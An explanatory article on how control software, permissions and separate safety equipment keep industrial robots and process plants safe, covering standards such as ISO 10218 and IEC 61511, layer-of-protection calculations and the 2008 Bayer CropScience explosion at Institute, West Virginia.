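# How control software and permissions determine the safety of robots

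## What decides how a robot moves, and what can stop it?

An industrial robot is a machine, most often a jointed arm, that moves under the control of a program its owner can replace. *Robotics — Safety requirements*, a standard that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published in February 2025, includes in its definition of "robot" the arm, the computer that controls it, and whatever people use to teach or program it, down to the communications interface. The software is therefore part of the robot, as is the network link through which somebody could change that software.

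Fences prevent many of the injuries that robots could cause. Preventing many of the others depends on which software is allowed to command the motors, what separate equipment can limit or stop them, and who is allowed to change or turn off those limits.

Suppose a warehouse has a robot arm that lifts boxes off a conveyor and stacks them on a pallet. A worker labels boxes at a bench a metre and a half beyond the arm's reach and occasionally walks over to collect a full pallet. A scanner monitors the strip of floor in between. At first the arm runs a fixed program that moves it through the same dozen positions in the same order, at the same speeds, all day. Then boxes start arriving in mixed sizes and at odd angles. The warehouse leaves the arm's hardware unchanged but replaces the program with a learned policy, a trained model that takes in sensor data (here, camera images) and outputs the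 next motion.

### From a goal to a motor current

Several layers of software turn a goal such as "next box onto the pallet" into motor movement, and the lower layers run faster. NIST, the US standards institute, long ago set out a hierarchy in which each level breaks a task into simpler objectives, down to a "servo level" that computes the motor signals. In a conventional robot, one computer does most of this. In *Main Controller*, Frigeni (2023) describes how this computer takes commands from the operator's panel, plans a path, works out a motion profile for each joint, sends set values to the motor drives and monitors the drives to check that the robot is moving correctly.

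A learned policy takes over the choice of path, but the layers underneath mostly stay. *Tune to Learn* (2026), a study of how controller settings affect robot learning, gives the numbers for a seven-jointed Franka arm. The policy puts out an action 50 times a second, which the software converts into a target position for each joint. An inner controller runs 1,000 times a second, so it gets through twenty cycles per target, and in each cycle it computes the torque (turning force) for the joints:

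$$\tau = K_p(q_{des} - q) - K_d\,\dot{q} + \tau_{ff}$$

Here *q* is the joints' current position, *q_des* is the target position the policy sets, and *q̇* is how fast the joints are turning. The first term pulls each joint towards its target like a spring, the second resists speed like a damper, and the last adds torque calculated in advance, for instance to carry the arm's weight. The software then clamps the torques to fixed limits and stops each from changing faster than 990 newton-metres per second, or about one newton-metre per cycle.

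The next layer down is the drives, the electronics that feed current to each motor. On *AthenaZero* (2026), a two-armed research robot, the drives divide the commanded torque by a motor constant to get a current, and correct that current 16,000 times a second. The brakes are the last layer. On a typical industrial arm, springs clamp them shut whenever the power goes off.

No term in the equation represents a person. If the target lies on the far side of the worker's shoulder, the inner loop will drive the arm there as accurately as it would to a box. The torque clamp limits how hard the joints push, which matters a great deal once the arm makes contact, but it doesn't affect where the arm goes.

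### Where a stop can cut in

The top layer can check a command before sending it. In *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (2026), an AI agent chooses short sequences of motion for several robots. On one of them, the Rainbow RB-Y1, the agent can dry-run a command to learn whether the robot would accept it. This helps a competent agent avoid bad commands but doesn't prevent them on its own.

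Motion controllers enforce limits of their own. PickNik's *ros2 control*, the documentation for a commercial robot-software package, lists two typical ones. A controller following a stream of velocity commands stops the robot if no new command arrives for 0.2 seconds, and a controller following a planned path can brake to a stop when the measured force passes 45 newtons, roughly the weight of a 4.5 kg box. The timeout catches a policy that has crashed, but not one that keeps sending wrong commands on time. *ENPIRE* (2026), a project in which robots improve their own policies, puts a torque limit on the gripper that caps the grip force whatever the policy outputs. The limit's stated purpose is to protect the gripper, the parts and the fixtures, so protecting people would require a limit chosen for that purpose.

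*Learning to Assemble the Soma Cube with Legal-Action Masked DQN* (2025) combines several kinds of stop on a Doosan arm that runs a learned policy. Software keeps the joints 5 or 10 degrees short of their mechanical limits, and a contact force above 5 newtons ends the motion. An operator can also stop the arm with a spoken word, a software message, or a physical button that disconnects the power. The software message travels through ROS 2, a widely used open-source robotics framework, and has no effect if the receiving computer has frozen. The button would still work in that case because it doesn't depend on software.

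The paper also gives 100 milliseconds for every emergency stop and a deceleration limit of 2 metres per second squared. At that deceleration, an arm moving at 1 metre per second takes half a second to stop and travels 25 centimetres in that time. So the 100 milliseconds must be the time until braking starts, unless the arm was moving very slowly.

A separate safety controller extends the idea of the stop button. It has its own sensors and its own line to the motor power, so it can work even if the main computer is wrong or switched off. Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* describes how the company developed one for Digit, its two-legged warehouse robot. The third generation had only a remote stop button. Engineers then added an external safety controller, but this created a new danger because the robot could fall over if the connection was lost. Next they put a safety PLC (programmable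 logic controller) on board to step in if the main control system had a bug or "made a bad decision". A safety PLC is an industrial computer that runs a fixed cycle of logic and is built and certified for safety work. This is the company's account of its own product and contains no test results, but the company acknowledges that the safety PLC was not enough and that every Digit in the field still works behind physical barriers.

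In the box-moving cell, the scanner feeds a safety controller of this sort. When somebody steps onto the strip of floor, the controller cuts the drive power and the brakes close, regardless of what the program or policy is commanding.

### Hazard, risk and safety function

ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2010) defines harm as physical injury or damage to health, a hazard as a potential source of harm, and risk as the combination of the harm's probability and severity. The swinging arm is a hazard whether or not anyone is near it. The risk depends on how often the worker comes within reach and how badly the arm would injure her. ISO tells designers to assume that any hazard will eventually lead to harm unless someone takes protective measures.

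A safety function is one whose failure can immediately raise the risk. The scanner's stop is a safety function, but stacking boxes neatly is not, unless the stack can topple on someone. A safe state is the condition a safety function puts the machine in. For this arm, that means standing still with the brakes closed and the power off. Turning the power off is not safe for every robot, as Digit's falls show.

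A safety function has to be specified exactly. IEC (2004), the International Electrotechnical Commission's introductory guide to IEC 61508, its general standard for electronic safety systems, gives the example of a rotating blade under a hinged cover. When the cover lifts by 5 millimetres or more, the circuit must cut the motor's power and apply the brake so that the blade stops within one second. A second requirement, safety integrity, sets how likely the function must be to work when needed. Engineers grade it in levels, and the grade covers the whole chain of switch, circuit, motor and brake. *Control systems*, from Britain's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), also includes utilities such as the power supply if the function depends on them.

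Equipment is safety-rated when its maker has designed and assessed it for a stated level of this reliability. An ordinary webcam may spot people well for years and still not be safety-rated, because nobody has established how often it would miss someone.

### Worn parts and shared mistakes

The ILO Encyclopaedia, a reference work on occupational safety, distinguishes two ways safety equipment can fail. Random hardware failures come from wear and tear and happen at unpredictable times. Systematic faults are errors in specification or design that have no effect until a particular combination of inputs or conditions triggers them.

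Suppose a thousand warehouses buy the same robot arm. If the brake wears out in one arm, the other 999 brakes still hold. But if the software misjudges the position of any box wrapped in reflective film, all thousand arms have that error from the day they are installed, and all of them will make it when they encounter such a box. ISO defines "failure" as the end of an item's ability to do its job, and notes that the definition does not apply to items consisting only of software. Software does not wear out, so an error in it was either there from the start or introduced by a later change.

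The difference matters because the standard remedy for random failure is duplication. If one sensor channel misses a person once in a thousand times and a second channel fails independently at the same rate, both miss the same person about once in a million times. If the misses come from an error that both channels share, the rate stays at one in a thousand. Adding a second copy of a learned policy likewise gives no protection against errors in the policy, because both copies contain them.

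The usual figures on what causes control-system incidents come from HSE's *Out of control* (2003), which carries its analysis over unchanged from a 1995 edition. According to FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe*, a trade-press summary, inadequate specification was the primary cause of 44% of the 34 incidents, and changes made after commissioning caused another 20%. Design and implementation caused 15%, operation and maintenance 15%, and installation 6%. The sample is small, a regulator's cases are not a random selection, and none of the incidents involved learned software. Still, more reliable parts would not have helped in the largest group, because the systems' requirements were wrong.

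### Four kinds of permission

Whether someone can make such a change depends on their permissions. For safety purposes, a permission is a command that a person or program can give and have carried out, regardless of what the staff handbook allows. If the settings page of a safety controller has no password, everyone on the network has permission to change those settings. Permissions fall into four kinds.

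| Kind of permission | In the box-moving cell |
|---|---|
| Which motions a program may command | Joint speeds and grip force up to a set limit |
| Where and when it may command them | Only above the conveyor and pallet, only in automatic mode, only while the strip of floor is empty |
| Whether a safeguard may be relaxed | Muting the scanner for the ten seconds in which a full pallet rolls out |
| Whether software or settings may be changed | Loading a new program or a newly trained model; redrawing the edge of the scanner's zone |

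Muting automatically and temporarily suspends a safeguard. A bypass disables it deliberately and is usually set by a person. If the bypass is forgotten, the machine still looks protected when it isn't.

ISO's 2025 robot standard does not sort permissions this way, but it has separate clauses for limits on motion, operating modes, a single point of control, the setting of safety-function parameters, and cybersecurity. The cybersecurity clause is new in this edition. IEC's 2004 guide put precautions against unauthorised people outside the scope of IEC 61508, which was easier to defend when changing a safety system usually meant opening a cabinet.

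The same arm can carry very different risks depending on how it is controlled and who can change its settings. When it runs the fixed program with the settings locked, an engineer can watch the full cycle and measure how far every motion stays from the bench. If any technician can raise the speed from the operator's panel, the scanner's zone, which was drawn for a slower arm, may then trigger the stop too late. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so at the Doosan arm's deceleration, doubling the speed from 1 to 2 metres per second increases the braking distance from 25 centimetres to 1 metre.

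If the warehouse installs the learned policy and the safety controller still enforces the speed limit and the boundary, nobody can list the arm's motions in advance any more, but the safety controller cuts the power when the arm passes either limit. The warehouse might then give the computer that runs the policy write access to the safety controller's settings, perhaps so that it can mute the scanner by itself when a pallet is ready. The limits are then only as dependable as that computer, even though the arm, scanner and brakes haven't changed.

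This is why ISO treats a robot alone as an incomplete machine and avoids the popular term "collaborative robot". Only an application, meaning the robot plus its tool, workpieces, task program and surroundings, can be validated as collaborative.

### Trust the controller, or limit it

A designer has to decide early whether to keep the safety-related system separate from the equipment's control system or have the control system carry out the safety functions itself. IEC allows either. If the control system carries out the safety functions, it becomes a safety-related system, and the engineering has to become more rigorous as the required integrity rises. If one system carries out several safety functions without enough independence between them, the whole system has to meet the requirements for the most demanding function.

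That burden is manageable for a few hundred lines of fixed logic. For a learned policy, it would mean showing that a very large trained model acts safely in every situation the cell can produce. As early as 2004, the IEC wrote that ordinary programmable electronics are usually too complex for all their possible behaviour to be tested.

The alternative is to leave the controller untrusted and limit what it can do. Woodman and Winfield proposed this for robots in general in 2010, with safety control as a separate, constant process running in parallel with the robot's other activities. Research robots now often have a similar shape. The designers of *AthenaZero* meant people to swap control methods without touching the safety infrastructure, and in *Energy-Efficient Quadruped Locomotion with Compliant Feet* (2026) the learned policy of a four-legged robot runs alongside separate tracking and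 safety modules. (A module with "safety" in its name is not thereby safety-rated.)

This approach is attractive because the part that needs proof stays small. A speed limit or boundary is the same whether a fixed program or a learned policy sits above it. But a limiter can only act on what it senses, and it has to act early enough for the brakes to take effect. The robot can also cause harm within these limits. The arm can stay inside its boundary, at a permitted speed, and drop a 15-kilogram box on the foot of a worker who has come for the pallet while the scanner is muted. Preventing that requires either making the grip a safety function too or no longer muting the scanner.

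## How does industrial process control keep a plant safe?

Chemical plants and oil refineries mostly limit the controller. Ordinary controls run the process, and separate equipment shuts it down when those controls fail. Engineers can calculate how often a vessel should be expected to burst under this arrangement, but the calculation depends on assumptions. An explosion in West Virginia in 2008 came after a plant had violated several of them in one day.

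### One vessel, four lines of defence

*Safety Life Cycle per IEC / ISA 61511* (Goteti, 2020), a set of slides from the controls maker Honeywell, gives the example of a vessel that may operate at up to 5 bar (roughly five times atmospheric pressure) and could start a major fire if it burst. A feedback loop normally controls the pressure. A transmitter repeatedly measures it, and a controller compares each reading with a set value of 3 bar and adjusts a valve to reduce the difference, closing it a little at 3.1 bar and opening it a little at 2.9 bar. All such loops together make up the plant's basic process control system.

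A control loop corrects disturbances in the process but can't correct its own faults. If the valve jams open, the controller keeps sending a command that has no effect, and the rising pressure triggers the other defences one after another.

| Pressure | What acts |
|---|---|
| 3.0 bar | The control loop holds the pressure here |
| 3.5 bar | An alarm sounds and an operator has to respond |
| 3.75 bar | The safety instrumented system closes a separate shut-off valve |
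| 4.0 bar | The relief valve opens |
| 5.0 bar | Maximum working pressure of the vessel |

An alarm helps only if someone responds to it correctly. Goteti assumes that operators fail to do so 10% of the time, and 50% to 100% of the time when they are under stress.

The safety instrumented system has its own pressure transmitter, logic solver (the computer, usually a safety PLC) and valve. The valve needs power to stay open, so a cut cable closes it. Engineers call this automatic shutdown a trip. The transmitter, logic solver and valve must together complete a trip within the process safety time, which is the time between the original failure and the burst.

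The relief valve needs no software because the pressure in the vessel pushes it open. If the vessel bursts anyway, gas detectors, fire-fighting systems and the emergency services can still reduce the harm.

### One rupture in 100,000 years

To estimate the risk, engineers use a layer of protection analysis. They start with how often something goes wrong and multiply by the chance that each layer fails to stop it. Goteti assumes that the control loop fails once in ten years (0.1 a year), that the relief valve fails one time in 100, and that a rupture always finds something to ignite it. With only those two layers, the vessel would burst 0.001 times a year, or once in a thousand years. The limit in the example, for an accident that kills one person, is 0.00001 a year. The trip therefore has to cut the rate by another factor of 100:

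$$0.1 \times 0.01 \times 0.01 = 0.00001 \text{ ruptures a year}$$

This product doesn't include the alarm because the alarm runs in the same controller as the loop. If that controller fails, the alarm may fail too.

The factor of 100 determines the trip's safety integrity level (SIL). The levels below come from the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional safety* (2009), which reproduces the 2003 edition of IEC 61511, the process industry's version of IEC 61508. (The IEC has since revised it.)

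| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Factor by which it cuts the risk | Dangerous failures per million hours, for functions in frequent or constant use |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 | 1 to 10 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 | 0.1 to 1 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 | 0.01 to 0.1 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 | 0.001 to 0.01 |

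A trip that fails exactly one time in 100 is on the border between SIL 1 and SIL 2, and Goteti counts it as SIL 2. The hourly failure rates normally apply to functions that have to act more than about once a year. A vessel trip may go years without acting, but the scanner beside a warehouse arm may have to stop the arm several times a day, so the hourly rates apply to the scanner.

SIL 4 is rare in process plants. Under the standard, designers whose analysis shows a need for SIL 4 are to consider making the process itself safer, or adding other layers of protection, before they rely on one system that is so hard to build and maintain.

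### When two layers share a sensor

Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the layers fail independently. Suppose the plant saves the cost of the second transmitter by letting the trip use the one in the control loop, and suppose that half of the loop's failures happen because this transmitter reads too low. The loop then opens its valve to raise a pressure that is already too high. The trip gets the same low reading and never acts, which leaves only the relief valve. For the other half of the failures all the layers still work as before:

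$$(0.05 \times 0.01) + (0.05 \times 0.01 \times 0.01) \approx 0.0005 \text{ ruptures a year}$$

That is about one rupture every 2,000 years, fifty times the limit. Making the trip's logic and valve ten times as reliable would hardly help, because it would reduce the second term from 0.000005 to 0.0000005 but leave the first term unchanged.

This is a common cause failure, and preventing it is the main reason IEC 61511 calls for keeping the safety system separate from the ordinary controls. The text that the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted allows the two systems to share a sensor or valve if an analysis confirms that the overall risk is acceptable. But when a shared part fails, it creates the emergency and may also disable the response to it. Designers also have to look for less obvious links, such as sludge that might plug both a sensor and the relief valve.

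Under the standard, a company may not claim that the ordinary controls, as a layer of protection, cut the risk by a factor of ten or more unless it builds them to the requirements for safety systems. As a result, nobody has to prove very much about them. On this logic, a plant could put a learned model in charge of the 3-bar loop and leave the trip and the relief valve unchanged. Somebody would still have to redo the risk calculation, because it assumed that a conventional loop would fail once in ten years. If the learned controller lost control of the pressure once a year, the vessel would burst ten times as often, at a rate of 0.0001 a year.

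Independence also depends on who can change the software. Under the standard, programming access to the non-safety functions must not be able to cause a dangerous failure of a safety function. If operators select bypasses in the ordinary control system, which then passes them to the safety system, the ordinary control system becomes safety-related too. The warehouse that lets its policy computer mute the scanner has the same problem. Separate hardware doesn't guarantee separation either if both systems are on a network that outsiders can reach, as the 2017 Triton attack on a plant's safety controller showed.

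### Why engineers can check the safety software

In each cycle, a safety PLC reads its inputs, runs its logic in the same order and sets its outputs. The trip on Goteti's vessel only has to check whether the pressure is above 3.75 bar. A technician can test this by feeding in a rising signal and watching whether the valve closes.

The choice of programming language helps keep the safety program simple. IEC 61511 covers software written in "limited variability languages", such as ladder diagrams, in which engineers combine ready-made functions from a library. General-purpose languages such as C or Java can express far more, but they also allow far more kinds of mistake, and a safety program written in one must meet the requirements of IEC 61508.

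The engineers also know the process. Before they design the safety system, they write down what could trigger it, at what value it must act, how fast it must respond and what the safe state is. For a pressure vessel, that list is short enough for other engineers to check line by line.

A company may use a general-purpose industrial PLC for a SIL 2 function based on the PLC's past record, provided the PLC passes a formal assessment. One condition, in a clause from 2003, is that the system uses neither artificial intelligence nor "dynamic reconfiguration", which means rearranging itself as it runs. The clause applies only to this route to approval, so it is not a general ban.

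Hardware needs a different kind of check because it can fail without anyone noticing. A shut-off valve that has stood open for a year may have seized, and nothing in normal operation would reveal it. A proof test looks for hidden faults like this one. If such faults appear at a rate λ, the chance that a part has one after time *t* is about λ*t*, as long as that number is small. Averaged over a test interval *T*, the probability of failure on demand is half the value at the end:

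$$PFD_{avg} \approx \frac{\lambda T}{2}$$

Goteti assumes one hidden fault in 10 years for an ordinary shut-off valve, one in 100 years for the transmitter and one in 1,000 years for the logic solver. With a test every year, the trip as a whole comes out at 0.05 + 0.005 + 0.0005 = 0.0555, which is only SIL 1. The valve accounts for nine-tenths of that, and the computer for less than a hundredth. Testing every month brings the total below 0.005. Fitting a second valve, so that either one can stop the flow, brings it to 0.008 with yearly tests, if the two valves never fail from the same cause. Both changes reach SIL 2. (The design that Goteti finally picks, with one better valve, comes to 0.0105 and just misses.)

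The tiny figure for the logic solver covers only hardware. If a programmer typed 37.5 bar instead of 3.75, the trip would fail every time, and Goteti notes that no mathematical model exists for systematic failures like this. Confidence in the program has to come from how people specified, wrote, reviewed and tested it, which is why the restrictions on language and complexity matter so much, though they don't help with a learned policy.

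A change to the program can invalidate the evidence from earlier tests, so plants control changes through a procedure called management of change. Under the standard, operators must not be able to alter the safety program from their screens. Engineers change it through a separate interface with its own access security. The standard suggests a new safety assessment after each modification, and every assessment team needs at least one senior person from outside the design team.

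### Interlocks and the people who bypass them

A permissive is a condition that must hold before an action may start. An interlock blocks or stops an action when conditions are dangerous. On a gas burner, a permissive might keep the fuel valve shut until a fan has cleared the chamber, and an interlock might close the valve again if the flame goes out. (In practice people often call both of them interlocks.)

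Both can block work unnecessarily. A sensor may break while the process is running normally, and technicians have to test equipment without shutting the plant down each time. Plants therefore need bypasses. The standard requires key locks or passwords on the bypass switches, and an alarm, an operating procedure or both to alert the operator that part of the safety system is in bypass. The specification must include how each bypass will end, and setting one should leave alarms and manual shutdown working. Under the standard, designers should also minimise the need for bypasses while the plant is running, since people will learn to defeat an interlock that regularly stops them from doing their jobs.

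### The explosion at Institute, West Virginia

This happened at the Bayer CropScience plant in Institute, where a vessel exploded on 28 August 2008 and killed two workers. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's final investigation report, *Pesticide Chemical Runaway Reaction Pressure Vessel Explosion* (2011), reconstructs the day in detail.

The unit made an insecticide called methomyl. Waste containing leftover methomyl went into a 4,500-gallon vessel called the residue treater, where the methomyl broke down in hot solvent. This reaction gives off heat and speeds up as temperature and concentration rise. Normally, the vessel already held circulating solvent at about 135 °C, so each small addition of methomyl broke down soon after it arrived. If waste went into a cold vessel, the methomyl would build up and could later react all at once.

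To prevent that, three permissives were supposed to keep the feed valve closed until the vessel was hot enough, the pressure was low enough and the solvent was circulating.

Some operators had got used to bypassing the temperature condition. The heater could reach only about 130 °C, so they would open the feed valve by hand when the temperature was still a few degrees too low and let the heat of the reaction raise it the rest of the way, which had worked before. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *CSB Issues Report on 2008 Bayer CropScience Explosion* (2011) quotes the Board's investigations manager as saying that managers also knew about earlier bypasses.

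That August the plant was restarting after a long shutdown, with a new residue treater and a new control system. At about 4 a.m. an operator opened the feed valve into a nearly empty vessel that nobody had filled with solvent or heated. The temperature permissive was bypassed, and so was the circulation permissive, which the programmers had left that way. That evening the temperature began to rise by about 0.6 degrees a minute. The heat was coming from the methomyl. A closed valve was keeping steam out of the heater, but the operator believed that the heater was working.

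The high-pressure alarm sounded at about 10.25 p.m. The operator suspected a blocked vent, a familiar fault, so he asked two colleagues to go and look and switched the cooling to full. Eight minutes later the vessel exploded. Both colleagues died, one of them in hospital 41 days later. The county's emergency director advised more than 40,000 residents to stay indoors.

The vessel had several layers of protection, but they depended on one another. Its designers had sized the relief system for a methomyl concentration of 1 or 2% (the Board's report gives both figures) and assumed that the interlocks would be active. The Board estimates that the vessel held at least 40% methomyl just before the reaction ran away. When people at the plant bypassed the interlocks, they also made the relief system useless, much as the shared transmitter disabled two layers at once in the vessel calculation.

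The human checks were also weak. Laboratory results took more than an hour to arrive. Four samples from further upstream had shown far too much methomyl, up to eight times the limit, but the staff were busy with faulty equipment and didn't review them. Nobody sampled the waste stream that fed the residue treater, because the procedure didn't require it and the pipework had no sampling point.

Bypassing a safety interlock was supposed to require a password that the operators didn't have. But supervisors commonly left themselves logged in so that operators could get past troublesome safeguards during start-up, which in practice gave the operators permission to bypass the interlocks.

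The plant also had no separate safety instrumented system. A 2005 hazard review had noted this, and also that operators could make unauthorised changes to the control program, but the review team didn't recommend improving access control. The team assumed that the interlocks would always be active and didn't check whether operators followed the procedures. It reviewed 37 parts of the process in 12 days of about six hours each, or roughly two hours per part.

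A separate system probably wouldn't have prevented the explosion on its own, because someone could have used a supervisor's open login to bypass it just as easily. A key that someone had to fetch, or an alarm that kept sounding while the bypass was active, might have done more.

The Board's press summary calls the override of the interlock a principal cause. The full report's list of five causes gives more space to untested equipment and poor training, and includes only the override's effect, which was that an unheated vessel was fed. The two accounts are compatible, because a working interlock would have kept the feed valve shut even though the start-up was going wrong for many reasons.

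### Where robots don't fit the model

The scanner, safety controller and brakes around the warehouse arm form the same kind of chain as the transmitter, logic solver and valve on Goteti's vessel, but it is harder to decide what the arm's chain should measure. The danger in the vessel depends on its pressure alone, so the trip needs only one threshold. The danger from an arm depends on where each joint is, how fast it is moving, what the gripper holds and where the nearest person is about to step, and no single sensor measures all of that. The Bayer vessel had a mild form of the same problem. No instrument measured the methomyl concentration, so the operator relied on temperature instead and was misled for hours.

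People also have less time to respond to a robot. The residue treater exploded nearly four hours after its temperature first began to rise steadily. An arm moving at 1 metre per second covers half a metre in half a second, which is too little time for a person to consider an alarm and respond.

The calculation also needs a failure rate to start from. Goteti can assume that a conventional pressure loop fails about once in ten years because the industry has long experience with such loops. Nobody has an equivalent record of how often a learned policy in a new warehouse will make a dangerous movement, so the same calculation can't be done for it.

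Finally, a plant usually has a known safe state, such as a closed feed valve and a vented vessel. At Institute, though, even full cooling could not have stopped the reaction by the time the alarm sounded. IEC 61511 also acknowledges that some processes are safe only while somebody keeps controlling them, which is normally true of a robot that balances on two legs.

Conventional robot cells, which ISO 10218 covers, avoid much of this by using one simple signal, such as an open gate, to represent a person's presence. A safety PLC can read that signal as easily as a pressure measurement.

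## How are conventional industrial robots kept from injuring people?

Many industrial robots work behind a fence with a gate. When somebody opens the gate, a switch signals the safety controller, which stops the arm. Designers must decide how the arm stops, what prevents it from restarting while a person is inside, and how to protect a technician who must stand beside a powered arm to program it. For robots without a fence, designers need another way to keep people at a distance or make contact harmless.

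The main rules are in ISO 10218, which has two parts. Part 1 is for robot manufacturers and covers the arm and its controller. *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025) covers the finished installation, including the gripper, the workpieces and the safeguards, and mostly concerns integrators, the firms that build robots into working cells.

Nelson Shea (2025), in *Warning! Explicit Content*, writes that the 2011 edition of Part 1 required just a few safety functions, while the 2025 edition requires more than 20. Nelson Shea, who has chaired the responsible ISO working group and works for the robot maker Universal Robots, says that every manufacturer has gaps to close. In Europe they have until March 2027, the deadline that CEN's *Robotics* (2025), the European edition of Part 1, gives countries to withdraw any conflicting national standards. The EU listed both parts of the new edition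 in its Official Journal on 7 September 2026, according to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, so a manufacturer that follows them can presume that it meets the legal requirements they cover.

### Stopping the arm

A person triggers an emergency stop, usually by pressing a red button. A safeguard such as the gate switch or the warehouse scanner triggers a protective stop, without anyone having to notice the danger first. The 2025 edition also makes the normal stop, used for example at the end of a shift, a safety function. According to IBF Solutions, a normal stop must not accidentally release the load, and it should discourage people from using the emergency stop as an off switch.

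A robot arm can stop in several ways. ISO 10218 refers to IEC 60204-1, a standard on the electrical equipment of machines, which defines three stop categories.

| Stop category | How the arm stops | Motor power afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The controller cuts the motor power at once, and the brakes stop the arm | Off |
| 1 | The motors slow the arm down under control, and then the controller cuts the power | Off |
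| 2 | The motors slow the arm down under control and go on holding it | On |

A category 0 stop needs nothing from the robot's program or its motors. But each joint brakes separately, so the arm can swing off its path, and frequent stops from full speed wear the brakes. A category 1 stop can keep the arm on its path. It relies on working motors and drives, so the safety controller normally also cuts the power after a fixed time, whether or not the arm has slowed down as it should. Emergency stops have to be category 0 or 1. (A robot that balances on two legs would fall over after either.)

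A category 2 stop leaves the motors powered so that the robot can resume work quickly, which helps if a person has to reach in every minute to load a part. But the motors could also move the arm at any moment. A safety function called monitored standstill therefore measures the joints throughout the stop and cuts the power if one of them moves.

After a protective stop, closing the gate must not restart the arm, because the person who opened it may still be inside. A restart interlock keeps the arm still until someone deliberately resets it, normally from a place outside the fence with a view of the whole cell. If a large machine blocks part of that view, the person at the reset button could still reset the interlock while someone is inside, which can be fatal. Part 2 has a separate clause on preventing people from being trapped inside.

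### Limits on speed and position

The robot's main controller is designed to keep the arm at the programmed speed. In a separate check called speed limit monitoring, the safety controller compares the measured speed with a limit and stops the arm if it is moving too fast. The most important limit is "reduced speed", which may be no higher than 250 millimetres per second. At that speed the arm takes two seconds to move half a metre, which usually gives an alert person time to step back.

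ISO lists several ways to limit where the arm can go. A mechanical limit is a solid stop that blocks a joint. An electro-mechanical limit uses a device such as a switch, which cuts the power when the joint reaches it. Software-based limiting compares the arm's measured position with a boundary stored in the safety controller. Dynamic limiting changes the boundary while the robot works, for example to close off one side of the cell while a person loads parts there.

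These methods differ in who can change the limit. To move a steel stop, someone has to go to the robot with a spanner, but somebody with the right login could change a software boundary from a desk.

The arm also travels some way after the safety controller orders a stop, so every boundary has to leave room for braking. Part 1 includes two functions, stopping time limiting and stopping distance limiting, that restrict the arm to motions it can stop within a set time or distance. Stopping time depends on the arm's speed, load and extension, and an annex sets out how manufacturers must measure it.

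### With a technician inside the fence

A technician teaching the robot a new position often needs to see the gripper from close up while the motors are on. The gate can't protect her then, so the robot has separate operating modes. ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025*, a summary by the US standards body, lists three: automatic, manual reduced speed and manual high speed. People select a mode either by using a selector that locks in each position, such as a switch with a removable key, or by entering an access code.

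In automatic mode, the robot runs its program and stops if the gate is open. In manual reduced-speed mode, a person may work inside the fence, but the arm stays below 250 millimetres per second and moves only while she holds down an enabling device. In manual high-speed mode, she can check a program at a faster pace but has much less time to react if the program is wrong.

An enabling device is a three-position switch, usually on the back of the robot's handheld control panel. The robot's arm can move only while the operator holds the switch in the middle position. The arm stops if the operator lets go or squeezes harder, because a frightened person may do either. Pressing the switch doesn't start any motion, so the operator still has to give a separate command.

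A colleague at a computer outside the cell might try to start the arm without knowing that anybody is inside. Under single point of control, no other source may start a motion or take control from the technician while she has local control through the handheld panel. In the warehouse, this rule has to apply to the computer that runs the learned policy too. If that computer can still send commands to the motors while she is teaching a position, the cell lacks a single point of control, even if her panel works perfectly.

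### One dangerous failure in a million hours

Safety functions can fail too, so machine builders usually grade each function's reliability by performance level (PL). ISO 13849-1, a general standard on the safety of machine controls, defines these levels, which correspond roughly to the safety integrity levels that process plants use.

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per million hours | Corresponding SIL |
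|---|---|---|
| PL a | 10 to 100 | none |
| PL b | 3 to 10 | SIL 1 |
| PL c | 1 to 3 | SIL 1 |
| PL d | 0.1 to 1 | SIL 2 |
| PL e | 0.01 to 0.1 | SIL 3 |

Most of the important safety functions on robots are rated PL d, which means between one dangerous failure in ten million hours and one in a million. A million hours is 114 years of continuous running, but if a thousand arms run day and night, a function at the weaker end of PL d will fail dangerously about nine times a year. Such a failure means the function won't work the next time somebody needs it, though it doesn't injure anyone by itself.

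The usual way to reach PL d is to build two channels that check each other. The gate has two switch contacts, each wired separately to its own processor, and either processor can cut the motor power on its own. The processors also compare their signals. If one contact sticks, one processor reads "gate open" and the other "gate closed", so the controller stops the arm and prevents a restart until the fault is repaired. ISO 13849-1 calls this a category 3 architecture (unrelated to the stop categories), which mainly requires that no single fault disable the safety function.

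Suppose each channel alone fails dangerously four times in a million hours, which is only PL b. If the comparison catches every single failure before the other channel fails as well, the function is lost only when one event disables both. If one failure in ten is of this kind, perhaps because water gets into the housing that both contacts share, the result is:

$$0.1 \times 4 = 0.4 \text{ dangerous failures per million hours}$$

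The gate reaches performance level d (PL d) only because it has both a second channel and a comparison between the two channels. Without the comparison, a stuck contact could go unnoticed for years, and the gate would again depend on a single channel while everyone believed it had two.

The 2011 edition of Part 1 required PL d with a category 3 architecture, or an equivalent SIL 2 design. *New standards for industrial robots* (Ferraro, Freda and Pera, 2025), a paper by staff at INAIL, Italy's public insurer for workplace accidents, describes the new edition based on its final draft. Manufacturers can now also use another architecture if the safety function fails dangerously less than 0.443 times in a million hours. This allows category 2, in which a single channel performs the safety function and separate equipment tests it at intervals. A good category 2 design may have the same calculated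 failure rate as a category 3 design, but if its one channel fails between tests, there is no second channel to take over.

In *The new robotics standard ISO 10218*, two employees of KEBA, a maker of industrial controls, wonder whether single-channel safety will now appear in robotics and then spread to other industries. The new failure-rate limit is stricter than PL d alone requires, which partly addresses this concern. But a second channel of a different design sometimes also catches design mistakes, which the calculated failure rate does not account for.

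Part 2 no longer requires PL d for every safety function. According to IBF Solutions, the default is PL d for the protective stop, the enabling function and reduced speed, but PL c for the emergency stop. The emergency stop has a lower default because it helps only if somebody notices the danger and reaches the button in time, so designers treat it as a backup for safeguards that work automatically. An integrator may depart from a default level after a more thorough risk assessment.

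### Robots too weak to do much harm

The 2025 edition of Part 1 also divides robots into two classes. According to Ferraro and colleagues, a Class I robot must have moving parts that weigh no more than 10 kilograms, a tool that can't exceed 250 millimetres per second, and an arm that can't push with more than 50 newtons. All other robots are Class II. The safety functions of a Class I robot only have to meet PL b, which a manufacturer can reach with a single unmonitored channel.

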